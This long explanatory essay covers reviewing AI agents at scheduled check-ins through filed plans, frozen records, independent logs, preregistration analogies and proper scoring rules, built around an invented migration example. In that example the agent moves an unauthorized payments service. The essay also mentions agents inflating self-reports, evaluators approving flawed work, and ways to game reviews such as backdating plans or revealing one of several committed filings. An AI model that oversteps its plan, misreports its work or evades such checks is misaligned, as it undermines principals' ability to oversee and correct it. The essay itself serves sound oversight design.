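# Plans and forecasts filed at AI agent check-ins, and how departures from them are scored

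## How a check-in with a filed plan and forecast works

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as a computer system that can plan and carry out actions in an open-ended setting, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. The paper distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, and from ordinary software, which cannot adapt to a loosely worded task. An agent usually consists of a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text) that issues commands to other programs. A long-running agent works on one assignment for days or weeks. Chan's *Visibility into AI Agents* compares an advanced agent to an employee with a lot of autonomy, who receives a high-level goal and reports back only occasionally.

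An agent's principal is the person or body it works for, who decides whether it may continue. The term comes from law and economics, as does the main reason for reviewing the agent's work, which is information asymmetry, meaning that whoever does the work knows more about it than whoever ordered it. Kolt (2026) applies this old problem to AI in *Governing AI Agents*. An employer often cannot tell whether an employee did a job well, because direct supervision is too expensive and performance figures can mislead, and judging the work gets harder as the job gets more complex. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months from a $100,000 investment, and asks whether the agent should have to seek the user's consent periodically, and how often.

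*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes "authorization decay", in which a permission that fitted the start of a job becomes excessive or unclear as the job changes, so that a command valid as the first step may be invalid as the fiftieth. But when permission has to be renewed too often, people tire of the requests and grant blanket approvals. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the owner grant one long-lived delegation and that each work cycle then receive its own short-lived authority, under the rules in force when the cycle begins. That renewal is automatic, whereas a check-in is a scheduled review at which the principal looks at the last period and decides whether to authorize the next.

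OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for very long tasks after limited use revealed unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. The company later restored access with limits. It also began to monitor whole runs instead of single actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to an outcome nobody would have approved.

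### One week of a migration

In an invented example, an agent is moving a firm's services (the programs that staff and customers use) to a new host, the company whose computers will run them. Before one 40-hour week, the agent files a plan (the actions it intends to take) and three forecasts (the results it expects).

| Entry | Filed before the week | Record after the week |
|---|---|---|
| Services to move | Ten named services, in a stated order | The agent moved eight in that order and postponed two after a fault at the new host at hour 20 |
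| Other services | None listed | The agent also moved the payments service |
| All ten moved by Friday | Probability 0.8 | Did not happen |
| An outage of over one hour | Probability 0.1 | Did not happen |
| Spending | 80% range of $3,400 to $4,800 | $5,100 |

A plan deviation is a difference between the actions filed and the actions taken. This week there were three, two omissions and one addition. A forecast error is a difference between the results forecast and the results that occurred. Spending was $300 above the top of a range that should contain the true figure four times in five, and an event with a stated probability of 0.8 did not occur. The outage forecast favored the outcome that occurred. Deviation and error partly overlap here because the agent's decision to postpone two services also determined the outcome of its forecast about all ten.

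### File, freeze, act, compare, decide

The agent files its plan and forecasts at the check-in before the week starts, and the principal can object to them there. The agent does not have permission to carry out a plan just because the principal has read it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture in which a plan becomes executable only once it carries the necessary decisions about policy and authority. Each step in such a plan also lists its inputs, outputs and expected side effects.

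The filing then gets a time stamp and goes into storage that the agent cannot edit. Otherwise the agent could change "ten services" to "eight services" after the fault at hour 20, and Friday's comparison would show no departure. Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study, putting their hypotheses and analyses in a dated public record before seeing the data. A dated amendment can still be added alongside the original.

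While the agent works, software outside its control keeps the records for the comparison, because agents are unreliable at reporting on their own work. In a March 2026 engineering post on long coding runs, Anthropic reported that agents tend to praise their own output confidently even when a human finds it plainly mediocre. A second agent acting as evaluator did better, but only after several rounds of tuning. At first it would find real faults and approve the work anyway. Bills and server logs avoid both problems because they don't depend on an agent's judgment of the work.

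Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, use the term indirect monitoring for inferring an agent's progress from the effects of its actions, such as changes in a shared file system, without asking it. They add that this can be less precise than asking, and less feasible where part of the environment can't be observed. In the migration it would work rather well. The host's invoice shows the spending. An uptime monitor, which contacts each service at short intervals and records any failure to answer, shows any outage. The host's list of running services shows the rest, including the payments service, which the agent's own summary might have left out.

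Proposals differ on how much to log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log, in which later edits leave a trace, with separate fields for the action the model proposed, the command that ran and the observable outcome. It excludes the model's written reasoning because this text varies between model versions and raises privacy and property concerns. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log reasoning traces too, including the plans an agent rejected. For a check-in, the narrower log is enough to establish whether the agent moved the payments service. The reasoning could help answer the later and harder question of why it did so.

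Finally, the principal decides whether to authorize the next week as proposed, authorize it with narrower permissions, demand an explanation first, or stop the work. In the framework of Tomašev and colleagues, the response to a failure depends above all on whether it can be undone. A reversible failure may lead to automatic reassignment of the task, while an irreversible one in critical work calls for termination or a human decision. By that standard, the two postponed services matter little, and the principal should take up the payments service first because a lost transaction may be hard to recover.

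### What makes an entry checkable

All of this presupposes entries that a record can confirm or contradict. A checkable entry names an action, sets a deadline and names the data source that will settle it, and the filing as a whole lists the things that the agent will not touch. Compare an entry such as "Continue the migration, keep disruption low and stay within a reasonable budget." Almost any week would satisfy that, including the one in the table. A checkable version of its first part would read:

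> Move the ten services listed below to the new host, in the order given, by 17:00 on Friday. The new host's list of running services at that time settles whether this happened. The probability that all ten will be on it is 0.8. Every other service, including payments, stays where it is.

Because of the last sentence, moving the payments service contradicts an explicit limit. If the filing omitted that sentence, the record would show only an addition, and the principal and agent could argue about whether "the migration" had always included payments. Someone also has to define the outage forecast before the week starts, because "an outage of over one hour" could mean a single break of 61 minutes in any one service or several shorter breaks that add up to more than an hour.

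Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *ANTE*, had to meet the same requirement on a far smaller scale. Before every action, their coding agents write a forecast in the exact terms that a checking program will use for the result. They forecast whether the test will pass, fail or give no answer, and whether the command will exit cleanly. The test forecast can be scored only when the action runs a check that the program can read. Tomašev and colleagues make the requirement a condition of delegation, which they call "contract-first decomposition". The delegator hands over a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely, and otherwise splits it into smaller tasks until each one meets that condition.

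A filed plan should not specify every detail. When Anthropic had one agent write specifications for others, it kept that agent from writing detailed technical instructions, because an early mistake in them would have spread through everything built on them. The migration plan likewise names the services and their order but leaves the individual commands to the agent. Open-ended research is the standard example of work whose results are hard to verify. A filing for such work will contain fewer checkable entries, so the check-in will support fewer conclusions.

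### The four combinations

An agent can keep its plan or depart from it, and its forecast can turn out right or wrong, which gives four cases. For a probability, "right" loosely means that the more likely outcome occurred, and for a range, it means that the actual figure fell inside it.

In the first case, the agent moves all ten services in order during the week and the bill comes to $4,200. This matches both the plan and the forecast, which suggests that the agent understood the job and did what it had filed. It doesn't show that the plan was good, because the agent may have chosen ten easy services or forecast a range wide enough to include any plausible bill, and a single success may be partly due to luck.

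Suppose instead that the agent moves the same ten services in the same order but spends $5,100. It followed its plan, but its cost estimate was off, probably because it had poor information about prices. One such miss proves little, since even an accurate forecaster's 80% ranges miss one week in five. The agent would still be at fault for following the plan if it had noticed on Tuesday that costs were rising and carried on because the plan said to.

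An agent that departs from its plan and still meets its forecast may have found a better way to do the task. Perhaps it learned that one service depended on another, changed the order, and moved all ten by Friday within budget. But an agent that skipped the backups to save time could have the same record. Good results on the filed measures don't show how the agent did on measures that nobody filed, so this is the case in which a principal who looks only at outcomes is most likely to miss a problem.

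When both the plan and the forecast fail, one plausible explanation is an outside shock, such as a fault at the new host that delays two services and raises the bill. Another is that the agent has lost track of its task. The principal cannot tell which happened from the comparison alone, and the order of events helps only partly. A fault at hour 20 can explain what the agent did at hour 21 but not why a payments service moved at hour 5, and the principal would need the log to know when the service moved.

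A real week seldom fits just one of the four cases. In the migration, the outage forecast was right, the other two were wrong, and the agent kept to the plan for eight of the ten services, so it makes more sense to judge each entry separately. Even then, the errors do not count as independent evidence. If the two failed 80% forecasts were unrelated, a well-calibrated agent (one whose stated probabilities match the observed frequencies) would see both fail in the same week 4% of the time. If one fault caused both failures, the figure could be as high as 20%.

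The score also depends on how departures are counted. The grading instructions in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) count extra actions against an agent only if they replace or prevent a declared step. That rule is sensible for measuring how much of a plan an agent completed, but applied to the migration, it would leave out the payments service.

### Three uses of the comparison, and what anyone has tried

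Under one view, the agent is held to its plan and must explain every unannounced departure. Under a second, the agent is free to choose its methods, and its forecasts are scored with a formula that rewards accurate probabilities. Under a third, the plan is provisional, and the reviewer checks whether the agent changed it openly, at the right time and for a good reason. A reviewer reading the Friday record would start with the payments service under the first view, with the $5,100 and the failed 0.8 forecast under the second, and with whether the agent filed an amendment at hour 20 under the third.

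An agent files a plan and probabilities for a period of days, then does the work. A principal then compares the filing with independent records and decides whether the agent may continue. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this whole procedure, and the existing evidence covers only parts of it.

The nearest practice is the "sprint contract" that Anthropic describes. Before each stage of a software project, the coding agent proposed what it would build and how to verify success, and a second agent, the evaluator, reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. The evaluator then used the finished program as a user would and failed the stage if the score on any criterion fell below a threshold. One stage had 27 criteria. The purpose was to produce better software, though, and the agents filed no probabilities and no human authorized the next stage. When a stronger model became available,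 the developer dropped the stages and kept a single evaluation at the end, having found that the evaluator was worth its cost only for tasks beyond what the model did reliably alone. This is one developer's experience with a few applications, but it suggests that the right interval between reviews depends on the model.

During training, the agents of Ge and colleagues went from 44% to 69% correct forecasts, though each forecast covered one action rather than a week of them. *Pro² Agent* (2026) has a research agent state the improvement it expects before each experiment. Takahara and Mizoguchi's *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) comes closer to a frozen record. Its agent enters hypotheses about crystal structures in a log it can add to but not erase, gives each a probability, and can change that probability only by attaching evidence that passes a validation check. Takahara and Mizoguchi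 compared it with a conventional planning agent in only three runs each. Across their tasks, every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported, which they acknowledge could mean either that the agent judged well or that it did not severely test the hypotheses it favoured. A principal would have the same doubt about a run of confident, successful forecasts at a check-in.

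Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested plan-following on a larger scale in *From Plan to Action*, which examined 21,120 runs of coding agents, but the plans came with the instructions and were not the agents' own. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recommends that human researchers preregister the experiments they run on agents, and the agents themselves register nothing.

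## The case for holding the agent to its plan: the model of preregistration

At Friday's check-in, the migration agent could truthfully report that it had moved nine services and caused no outage longer than an hour. But the plan listed ten services, and the agent also moved the payments service, which was not on the list.

An agent that chooses its measure of success on Friday can choose whatever went well that week, and almost any week's work contains something that did. Filing a plan on Monday prevents this. It also means that the principal only has to notice a departure, and the agent has to explain it. Without a plan, the principal has to work out what a competent agent would have done and argue that this one fell short, which is hard for someone who knows less about the work than the agent does. A plan also lets the principal notice departures early. Moving the payments service, for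 example, is a departure from the moment it happens, before anyone knows whether it did harm.

Scientists have spent decades on a close relative of this argument.

### Preregistration and registered reports

*The preregistration revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes prediction, which tests a hypothesis on new observations, from postdiction, which derives a hypothesis from observations already made. Science needs both, but a postdiction that is mistaken for a prediction looks better supported than it is. *Preregistration in practice* (Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways this happens. In HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), researchers find a pattern and then write as if their theory had led them to expect it. In p-hacking, they let the data guide choices such as which participants to exclude, often until the result passes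 the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Clinical trials have a related fault, outcome switching. As *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* explains, a report may drop the registered main outcome, demote it to a secondary one, introduce a new one or change the time of measurement. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures 14 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Outcomes in real trials tend to be correlated, which lowers the figure, but a researcher who picks the outcome afterwards still has much more than a 5% chance of a false success. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that picks its measure of success after the work is done.

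Preregistration removes the choice by fixing the main outcome, hypotheses and analysis in advance. The researcher then runs the study, reports the registered analysis as a test, and labels any other analysis as exploration. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) traces the idea to the logician Charles Peirce, who argued in 1878 that a hypothesis should be posed as a question before anyone makes the observations that test it. In medicine, a 1997 US law led to the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. By 2005, a committee of leading medical journal editors required registration as a condition of publication.

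A registered report goes further by splitting a journal's peer review into two stages. At the first stage, reviewers assess the question, the methods and the planned analysis before there are any results. They can ask for changes, and if the plan satisfies them, the journal grants "in-principle acceptance", a promise to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers keep to the plan and interpret the results fairly. The researchers then do the study and submit the full paper. At the second stage, reviewers check whether the study followed the plan and whether the evidence supports the conclusions, but they may not raise new objections to the methods. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, any change to the plan after acceptance has to be minor and needs the editor's approval.

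### Results before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the measure meant to decide whether the treatment worked. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, only two did. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

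Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If researchers had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, 12 to 14 of the trials could have claimed success, depending on whether the two that did succeed are among the 12. That is 48% to 56%, close to the 57% of the earlier period.

This fits the theory closely, but the design can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for some rival explanations. For instance, trials used placebos about as often in both periods, and industry ties should have made results more favourable. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less to add, and they state that their study does not show causation.

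*Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) avoided part of this problem by comparing trials that addressed the same medical question. Among the 165 trials in the main comparison, those not registered in advance tended to show larger benefits, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.81 (1 would mean no difference). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.02, so the result is in the expected direction but does not rule out no difference.

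The contrast is bigger in psychology, where Chambers and Tzavella cite a study in which 56% of registered reports failed to confirm their first hypothesis, against 4% of ordinary articles. They warn that researchers who are guaranteed publication may test riskier ideas, and that careful researchers may be more likely to choose the format. Van den Akker and colleagues excluded registered reports and compared 193 psychology studies that had ordinary preregistration with 193 similar studies that had none. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results or smaller effects.

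Findings from other fields also conflict. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* found significant results in 53% of registered acupuncture trials and 56% of unregistered ones, about the same share. In parapsychology, *Study preregistration* found support for 16% of preregistered hypotheses and 47% of the others. So registration alone has no dependable effect on results. The largest difference comes from the format in which outsiders examine the plan beforehand and check the paper against it afterwards. That format also guarantees publication, and nobody has isolated which of these features causes the difference.

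### A registry needs someone to read it

One reason registration might fail is that nobody checks published reports against it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015. They found the outcomes that the researchers had specified before each trial began and searched the published report for each one. If the researchers had declared a change in the report, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported, so their figures cover only undeclared changes.

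The reports gave 76% of the specified primary outcomes correctly, and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without disclosing the additions, more than five per trial. Editors at two of the journals said they lacked the space to report every specified outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the added outcomes.

The team found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials and sent a correction letter about each to the journal that had published it. All five journals were listed as endorsing a reporting guideline that requires authors to declare and explain such changes, but they published only 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, which had taken the team one to seven hours per trial. Editors at *JAMA* wrote that inaccurate registrations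 were more a matter for the people who run the registries. *The Lancet* printed most of the letters and left the trial researchers to answer them.

In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the researchers' replies and found errors or other problems in nearly all of them. That verdict deserves some caution, because the team was assessing its own critics. Some researchers wrote that trials are hard work, others that they had no wish to manipulate the findings or that the main results would have been the same anyway. But none of these three answers explains why an outcome changed. An agent could easily give its principal a similar answer, for example that the payments service moved but no transactions were lost.

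Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* raised a better objection, that plans can be wrong and prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues answered that the guideline allows changes and only asks authors to disclose and explain them. The most defensible version of holding an agent to its plan likewise lets the agent depart from the plan if it discloses and explains the change.

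Researchers still change trial outcomes without disclosing it. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every version of an entry, and Forbes, Lackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, used that history to study 54 trials. In 26 of them, researchers had added, removed, reclassified or substantially redefined a primary outcome. Of the 51 trials with any substantive change, 90% disclosed nothing about it in either the registry or the publication, and most of the changes entered the registry after the researchers had finished collecting data on the primary outcome. Many changes only clarified a definition. Two trained reviewers agreed on how serious the changes were in only 74% of the trials, so even a complete record of amendments leaves a good deal to judgment.

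For a check-in, this means naming in advance who makes the comparison and what that person can do about the result. The COMPare team could only write letters, whereas a principal can refuse to authorize the next week's work. The comparison should also be faster, because a principal can check an entry against the new host's list of running services in seconds, while checking a medical paper takes an afternoon. But if the principal never reads the plans, they are no more useful than trial registrations that nobody checks.

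### Proving that the plan came first

Comparing an agent's plan with its work is worthless if the agent wrote Monday's plan on Thursday, after doing the work. A principal who receives the plan on Monday and keeps a copy knows it was written by then. Proving the date to an auditor or a paying client is harder, because whoever controls a computer's clock or signing key can backdate a file.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest, which is 64 characters long for SHA-256, a common choice. The same file always gives the same digest. Changing "ten services" to "eight services" gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same digest. On Monday, the agent publishes the digest of its plan but can keep the plan confidential until Friday. It then hands over the plan, and anyone can recompute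 the digest and check that it matches the published one.

A matching digest shows that the file is the one the agent committed to, but not when the agent committed to it. Proving the date requires entering the digest in a record that neither the agent nor the principal can alter, such as the books of a registrar both trust or a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers share and extend in a fixed order. If the digest is in a block from Monday morning, the plan existed by then. The action log must also show that the work started later, or the "plan" may describe work already done.

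An agent could also publish the digests of five different plans on Monday and on Friday reveal only the one that best fits what it did. Goldacre and colleagues found a trial with three different sets of specified outcomes, in two registries and a protocol from the same period, which gives authors a similar choice, whatever the reason for the differences. The remedy is a rule that allows only one filing per period, in one agreed place, and treats anything later as an amendment.

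### Two proposals that bring preregistration to AI

In a position paper, Vaccaro asks researchers to preregister their experiments on AI agents. She ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary first number to pull later estimates towards it, varying the model, the instructions and other details. Some versions showed strong anchoring like that seen in humans, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher who reported only one of them could support almost any conclusion. Horton and colleagues had argued in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to try many versions without disclosing them, so the need for a public commitment grows.

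Her template binds the researcher rather than the agent. The researcher fills in the exact model version, the full text of the instructions, the planned analysis and a statement that data collection has not begun.

Parts of the template would still suit an agent's filing. Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose their pilot runs, because someone can try many versions of a study and register only the one that worked. Similarly, an agent that has done half the week's work before Monday without disclosing it can file a plan that it is almost certain to keep. Vaccaro also accepts designs that proceed in stages if the researcher fixes the decision rules beforehand, such as making a test harder if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. In the migration, Monday's plan could have included the line "If the new host develops a fault, postpone the affected services and continue with the rest." Postponing two services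 at hour 20 would then have been part of the plan.

*ERC-8412* is a draft standard for automated payments on Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs ("contracts") that can hold and release money. According to the draft, software can't verify most of what agents buy by computing it again, because a model may produce different text each time and someone has to judge whether a document is good enough. So before any evidence exists, the paying party registers a digest of its acceptance criteria and a list of obligations, each marked as required or waivable. When the work arrives, a verifier records each obligation as met, waived, unmet or not applicable. If the verifier declares the work satisfactory but has recorded a required obligation as unmet, the contract rejects the verdict.

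The draft cites COMPare and presents this rule as a way to automate what the volunteers did by hand. For the migration, "all ten services on the new host by 17:00 on Friday" would be a required obligation, so a verifier could not mark it unmet and still pass the week. But the contract can only check that the verifier's statements agree with each other, so it will accept a passing verdict from a verifier who wrongly records the obligation as met.

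The rules are also still changing, and setting criteria in advance locks in any mistakes they contain. One reviewer noticed that an early version allowed a program to record a case as expired and then overwrite that with "satisfied" in the same block. Another pointed out that a deadline fixed at the start may pass while an appeal is still open, citing a prediction market where disputes usually took about three hours to resolve but 88 hours when they escalated to a vote.

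*ERC-8412* stops the buyer and the judge from changing the standard after they have seen the work. It doesn't govern how the agent does the work, and it wouldn't cover the payments service unless the criteria required the agent to leave other services alone. So neither proposal holds an agent to what it said it would do.

### Registering a fact and registering one's own conduct

A scientist who registers the hypothesis that a drug lowers blood pressure cannot make the drug work, so a matching result tells her something about the drug. An agent that files a plan to move ten services can make the plan come true by moving them. The match is then evidence about the agent's reliability, not about whether the services should have been moved.

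An agent's filed plan is better compared to a registered analysis plan than to a registered hypothesis, because an agent controls its actions as fully as a researcher controls her analysis. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* argues that scientists conflate the two kinds of registration. Registering a prediction clarifies where a hypothesis came from, while registering an analysis plan constrains how the researcher produces the evidence. The agent's forecast corresponds to the prediction.

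Preregistration protects readers from false findings, while a filed plan mainly protects the principal from actions that nobody authorized. An undisclosed change of outcome does harm even when the researcher means well, because choosing among many outcomes raises the chance of a false success. The same reasoning applies to an agent's measures of success, but not to every step it takes. If the agent moves the third service before the second and nothing depends on the order, the principal loses nothing, and the only reason to ask about the change is to learn whether the agent's filings are reliable.

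Disclosing a departure afterwards also helps less with an agent than with a trial. A reader who learns that a trial switched its outcome can still discount the result, but a principal who learns on Friday that the agent moved the payments service on Tuesday cannot recover the transactions lost in between. The agent should therefore need approval before it departs from the plan on steps that are hard to undo, as researchers do with a registered report. For other steps, it can be enough to declare the change and give the reason.

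Registered reports also commit the journal to publishing the study whatever the results, so researchers gain nothing by departing from the plan to get better ones. Check-ins lack this protection by default. A principal may approve a plan on Monday and judge only the outcome on Friday. If a developer then trains or selects agents on those judgments, the process will favour agents that drop the plan whenever doing so improves the numbers. A principal who wants the plan kept would have to promise not to hold a bad result against an agent that followed an approved plan.

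### A mistaken instruction, carried out exactly as filed

The main objection to holding an agent to its plan is that the plan can be wrong. Suppose the principal told the agent to erase the old host once all ten services had moved, and forgot that the host holds the firm's only archive of invoices. The agent files "erase the old host, Friday, 16:00". It moves the services in order, without an outage and within budget, and erases the host on schedule. The record shows no deviation, and a principal who reviews weeks by their deviations would call this the best one so far. *ERC-8412* makes a similar point about digests, that work can match its digest and still miss its purpose.

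A strict reading of the commitment makes the problem worse. If the agent had noticed the archive on Friday morning and left the old host alone, it would have had to explain a deviation. On the milder reading, a change counts as correct if the agent declares and explains it, so sparing the archive would only require a sentence of explanation. But under either reading, an agent that never looks for an archive has no deviation on its record.

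Defenders of the filed plan can reply that the principal could read the line about erasing the old host from Monday on. Without a filing, the principal would have learned of the step only after it happened. Registered reports rest on the same idea, since first-stage reviewers can correct a design before anyone spends money on it. Some evidence suggests that this helps. Chambers and Tzavella describe a preprint by Soderberg and colleagues in which 353 scientists rated registered reports well above ordinary papers for rigour and overall quality, though the blinding was only partial and better researchers may choose the format. Van den Akker and colleagues found that even ordinary preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a calculation of the required sample size, perhaps because people plan better when they write a plan for others to read.

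The reply holds only if the plan lists the erasure on its own line, not under "complete the migration", and someone who knows about the archive reads that line before Friday. That is less likely if the plan runs to 200 entries. The comparison with registered reports is weakest on the reader's knowledge, because journal reviewers examine a plan that other people wrote, while the principal is reading back their own instruction. Whoever forgot the archive when giving the order may well forget it again when approving the plan. A second reader from the accounts department would probably do better. It would probably also help to list the side effects of each step, as one of the agent architectures described earlier requires, since an entry such as "erases 40,000 files that are not on the new host" would remind the principal of what they had forgotten.

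Some problems with a plan arise only after it is filed, so even the most careful reader could not have objected to them. Suppose an agent files a plan on Monday to erase an old host's disk, and on Wednesday a clerk copies the invoices there and deletes the originals. The invoices survive only if the agent checks the disk before erasing it and then departs from its plan.

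## The case for scoring the forecasts

Suppose the agent with orders to erase the old host had also filed a forecast on Monday, giving a 0.98 probability that the accounts department could still open every invoice on Saturday. Erasing the disk would still match the plan, but the failed forecast would show that the agent had misunderstood something about the firm. The principal would have a reason to find out what else it had misunderstood before authorizing another week.

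Scoring forecasts also fits what the principal wants, which is to have ten services running on the new host, mostly regardless of which one moved first. An agent judged on its forecasts can change the order without having to justify it. Forecasts also build a track record across different tasks, which plans don't, because a probability of 0.9 means the same in a migration as in a tax return, even though the two have no steps in common. Once the principal knows how often the agent's 0.9 forecasts come true, it can decide how much money to hold in reserve or how long to leave between check-ins.

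A forecast score rewards accuracy rather than good results, so an agent that files a 0.9 probability of a long outage and then causes one will score very well. But the principal would have seen that forecast on Monday and could have refused to authorize the week's work. The principal can use the score to decide how far to rely on such warnings, and still has to judge the results separately.

Research on people gives this view some support. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues had 1,850 volunteers forecast world events for ten months. They judged some volunteers only on accuracy, some only on the quality of their reasoning, and some on both equally. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the accuracy group's error was 16% lower than the reasoning group's, and the mixed group's error was 10% lower than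 the reasoning group's. Volunteers judged on their reasoning did share knowledge more usefully with others. But "reasoning" here meant following guidelines for good forecasting, which is different from keeping to a filed plan, and the volunteers could not influence the events they forecast. An earlier set of experiments, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), found that judging people on their process worked better than judging them on outcomes in simple tasks, but not in more complex ones.

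### The Brier score and why honesty pays

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score for weather forecasts that was meant to give forecasters no reason for "playing the system" by stating something other than what they believed. The Brier score of a single forecast is now usually defined as (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Brier's own version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, and some researchers still use that scale.

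To see why this score encourages honesty, let q be the probability that a forecaster believes and p the one that she states. She expects the event with probability q, so her expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Multiplying out both sides confirms that they are equal. Her forecast, p, does not affect the last term, q(1 − q). The term before it is a square, so it is never negative and is zero only when p = q. She therefore minimizes her expected loss by stating exactly what she believes. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) reaches the same result with calculus.

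If she believes the probability is 0.8 and reports 0.8, her expected loss is 0.16. If she reports 0.6, her expected loss rises by 0.04 to 0.20. Reporting certainty also gives 0.20, so overstating her confidence by 0.2 raises her expected loss as much as understating it by 0.2.

Other natural-looking formulas fail this test. Suppose the principal scores the absolute difference between p and y instead of its square. The same forecaster then expects a loss of 0.32 if she says 0.8 but only 0.20 if she says 1, so she does better by feigning certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show how much damage this kind of fault can do. They took air-pressure forecasts from five runs of a weather model. The runs agreed with each other too closely, and the typical error was about 1.55 times the typical spread between them. They then used several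 scoring rules to choose a factor by which to multiply the spread. Under four proper rules, the best-scoring factors were between 1.62 and 2.41. Under an improper one, the linear score, the best-scoring factor was 0.05, which would have made the spread even narrower.

The proof assumes that the forecaster cannot affect the outcome, which is true of the weather but not of an agent's own work.

### The logarithmic score

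The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 0.8 receives a penalty of 0.22 if the event occurs and 1.61 if it doesn't. This rule is also strictly proper. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the well-known forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, another, uses the logarithmic score.

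The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. If an agent says 0.99 and is wrong, its Brier score is 0.98 and its logarithmic score is 4.6. If it says 0.9999 and is wrong, the Brier score rises only slightly, to 0.9998, but the logarithmic score doubles to 9.2. A failed forecast of exactly 1 has an infinite logarithmic score, so the agent's average would stay infinite however well it forecast later. A principal who uses the logarithmic rule should probably forbid forecasts of exactly 0 or 1.

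The logarithmic score is also sensitive to errors in the record. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that if a constant share of outcomes is mislabeled, a forecaster can score better by avoiding extreme probabilities than by stating the true probability. If an uptime monitor reports a false outage in one week out of a hundred, for example, an agent that rightly thinks a real outage almost impossible will take a heavy penalty each time. The problem goes away if the agent forecasts what the monitor will report, which is another reason to name the data source in the filing.

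### Scoring a range

The spending forecast was a range, so it needs a different formula. Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score, which is the width of the range plus a penalty if the result falls outside it. The penalty is 2/α times the distance between the result and the nearest end of the range, where α is the share of results expected to fall outside it. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so the distance is multiplied by 10.

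The multiplier makes the score proper, which means the agent minimizes its expected penalty by reporting an honest 80% range. Raising the top of the range by $1 adds 1 point to the penalty for width, but removes 10 points if the bill is above the range. Raising it therefore helps only if the chance of such a bill is more than 10%. The same reasoning applies at the bottom, so the best range leaves a 10% chance of a miss on each side.

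Checking how often the ranges contain the result and preferring the narrower ones can favor a worse forecasting method. Gneiting and Raftery tested three methods of producing 95% ranges on 100,000 simulated forecasts each, and the ranges from all three contained the result about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest ranges averaged 3.79 wide, against 4.00 for the best method, because it shrank its range to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest. Its average loss on the interval score was 10.64, against 9.55 for the best method.

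The principal can now score all the forecasts from the migration week. The agent gave a probability of 0.8 to moving all ten services and did not move all ten, so the penalty is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Its forecast of 0.1 for an outage gets a penalty of 0.01. The spending range was $1,400 wide and the bill was $300 above it, so the interval score is 1,400 + 10 × 300 = 4,400. That score is in dollars, so the principal can't average it with the other two.

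The two Brier scores average 0.325, which is worse than the 0.25 an agent would have scored by answering 0.5 to everything. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, converts Brier scores to a percentage, (1 − √Brier) × 100%, on which always answering 0.5 gives 50%. This week's score is 43%. Even an honest, well-informed agent can score this badly in a week, because when it says 0.8 it will take a loss of 0.64 one time in five.

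### Calibration and discrimination

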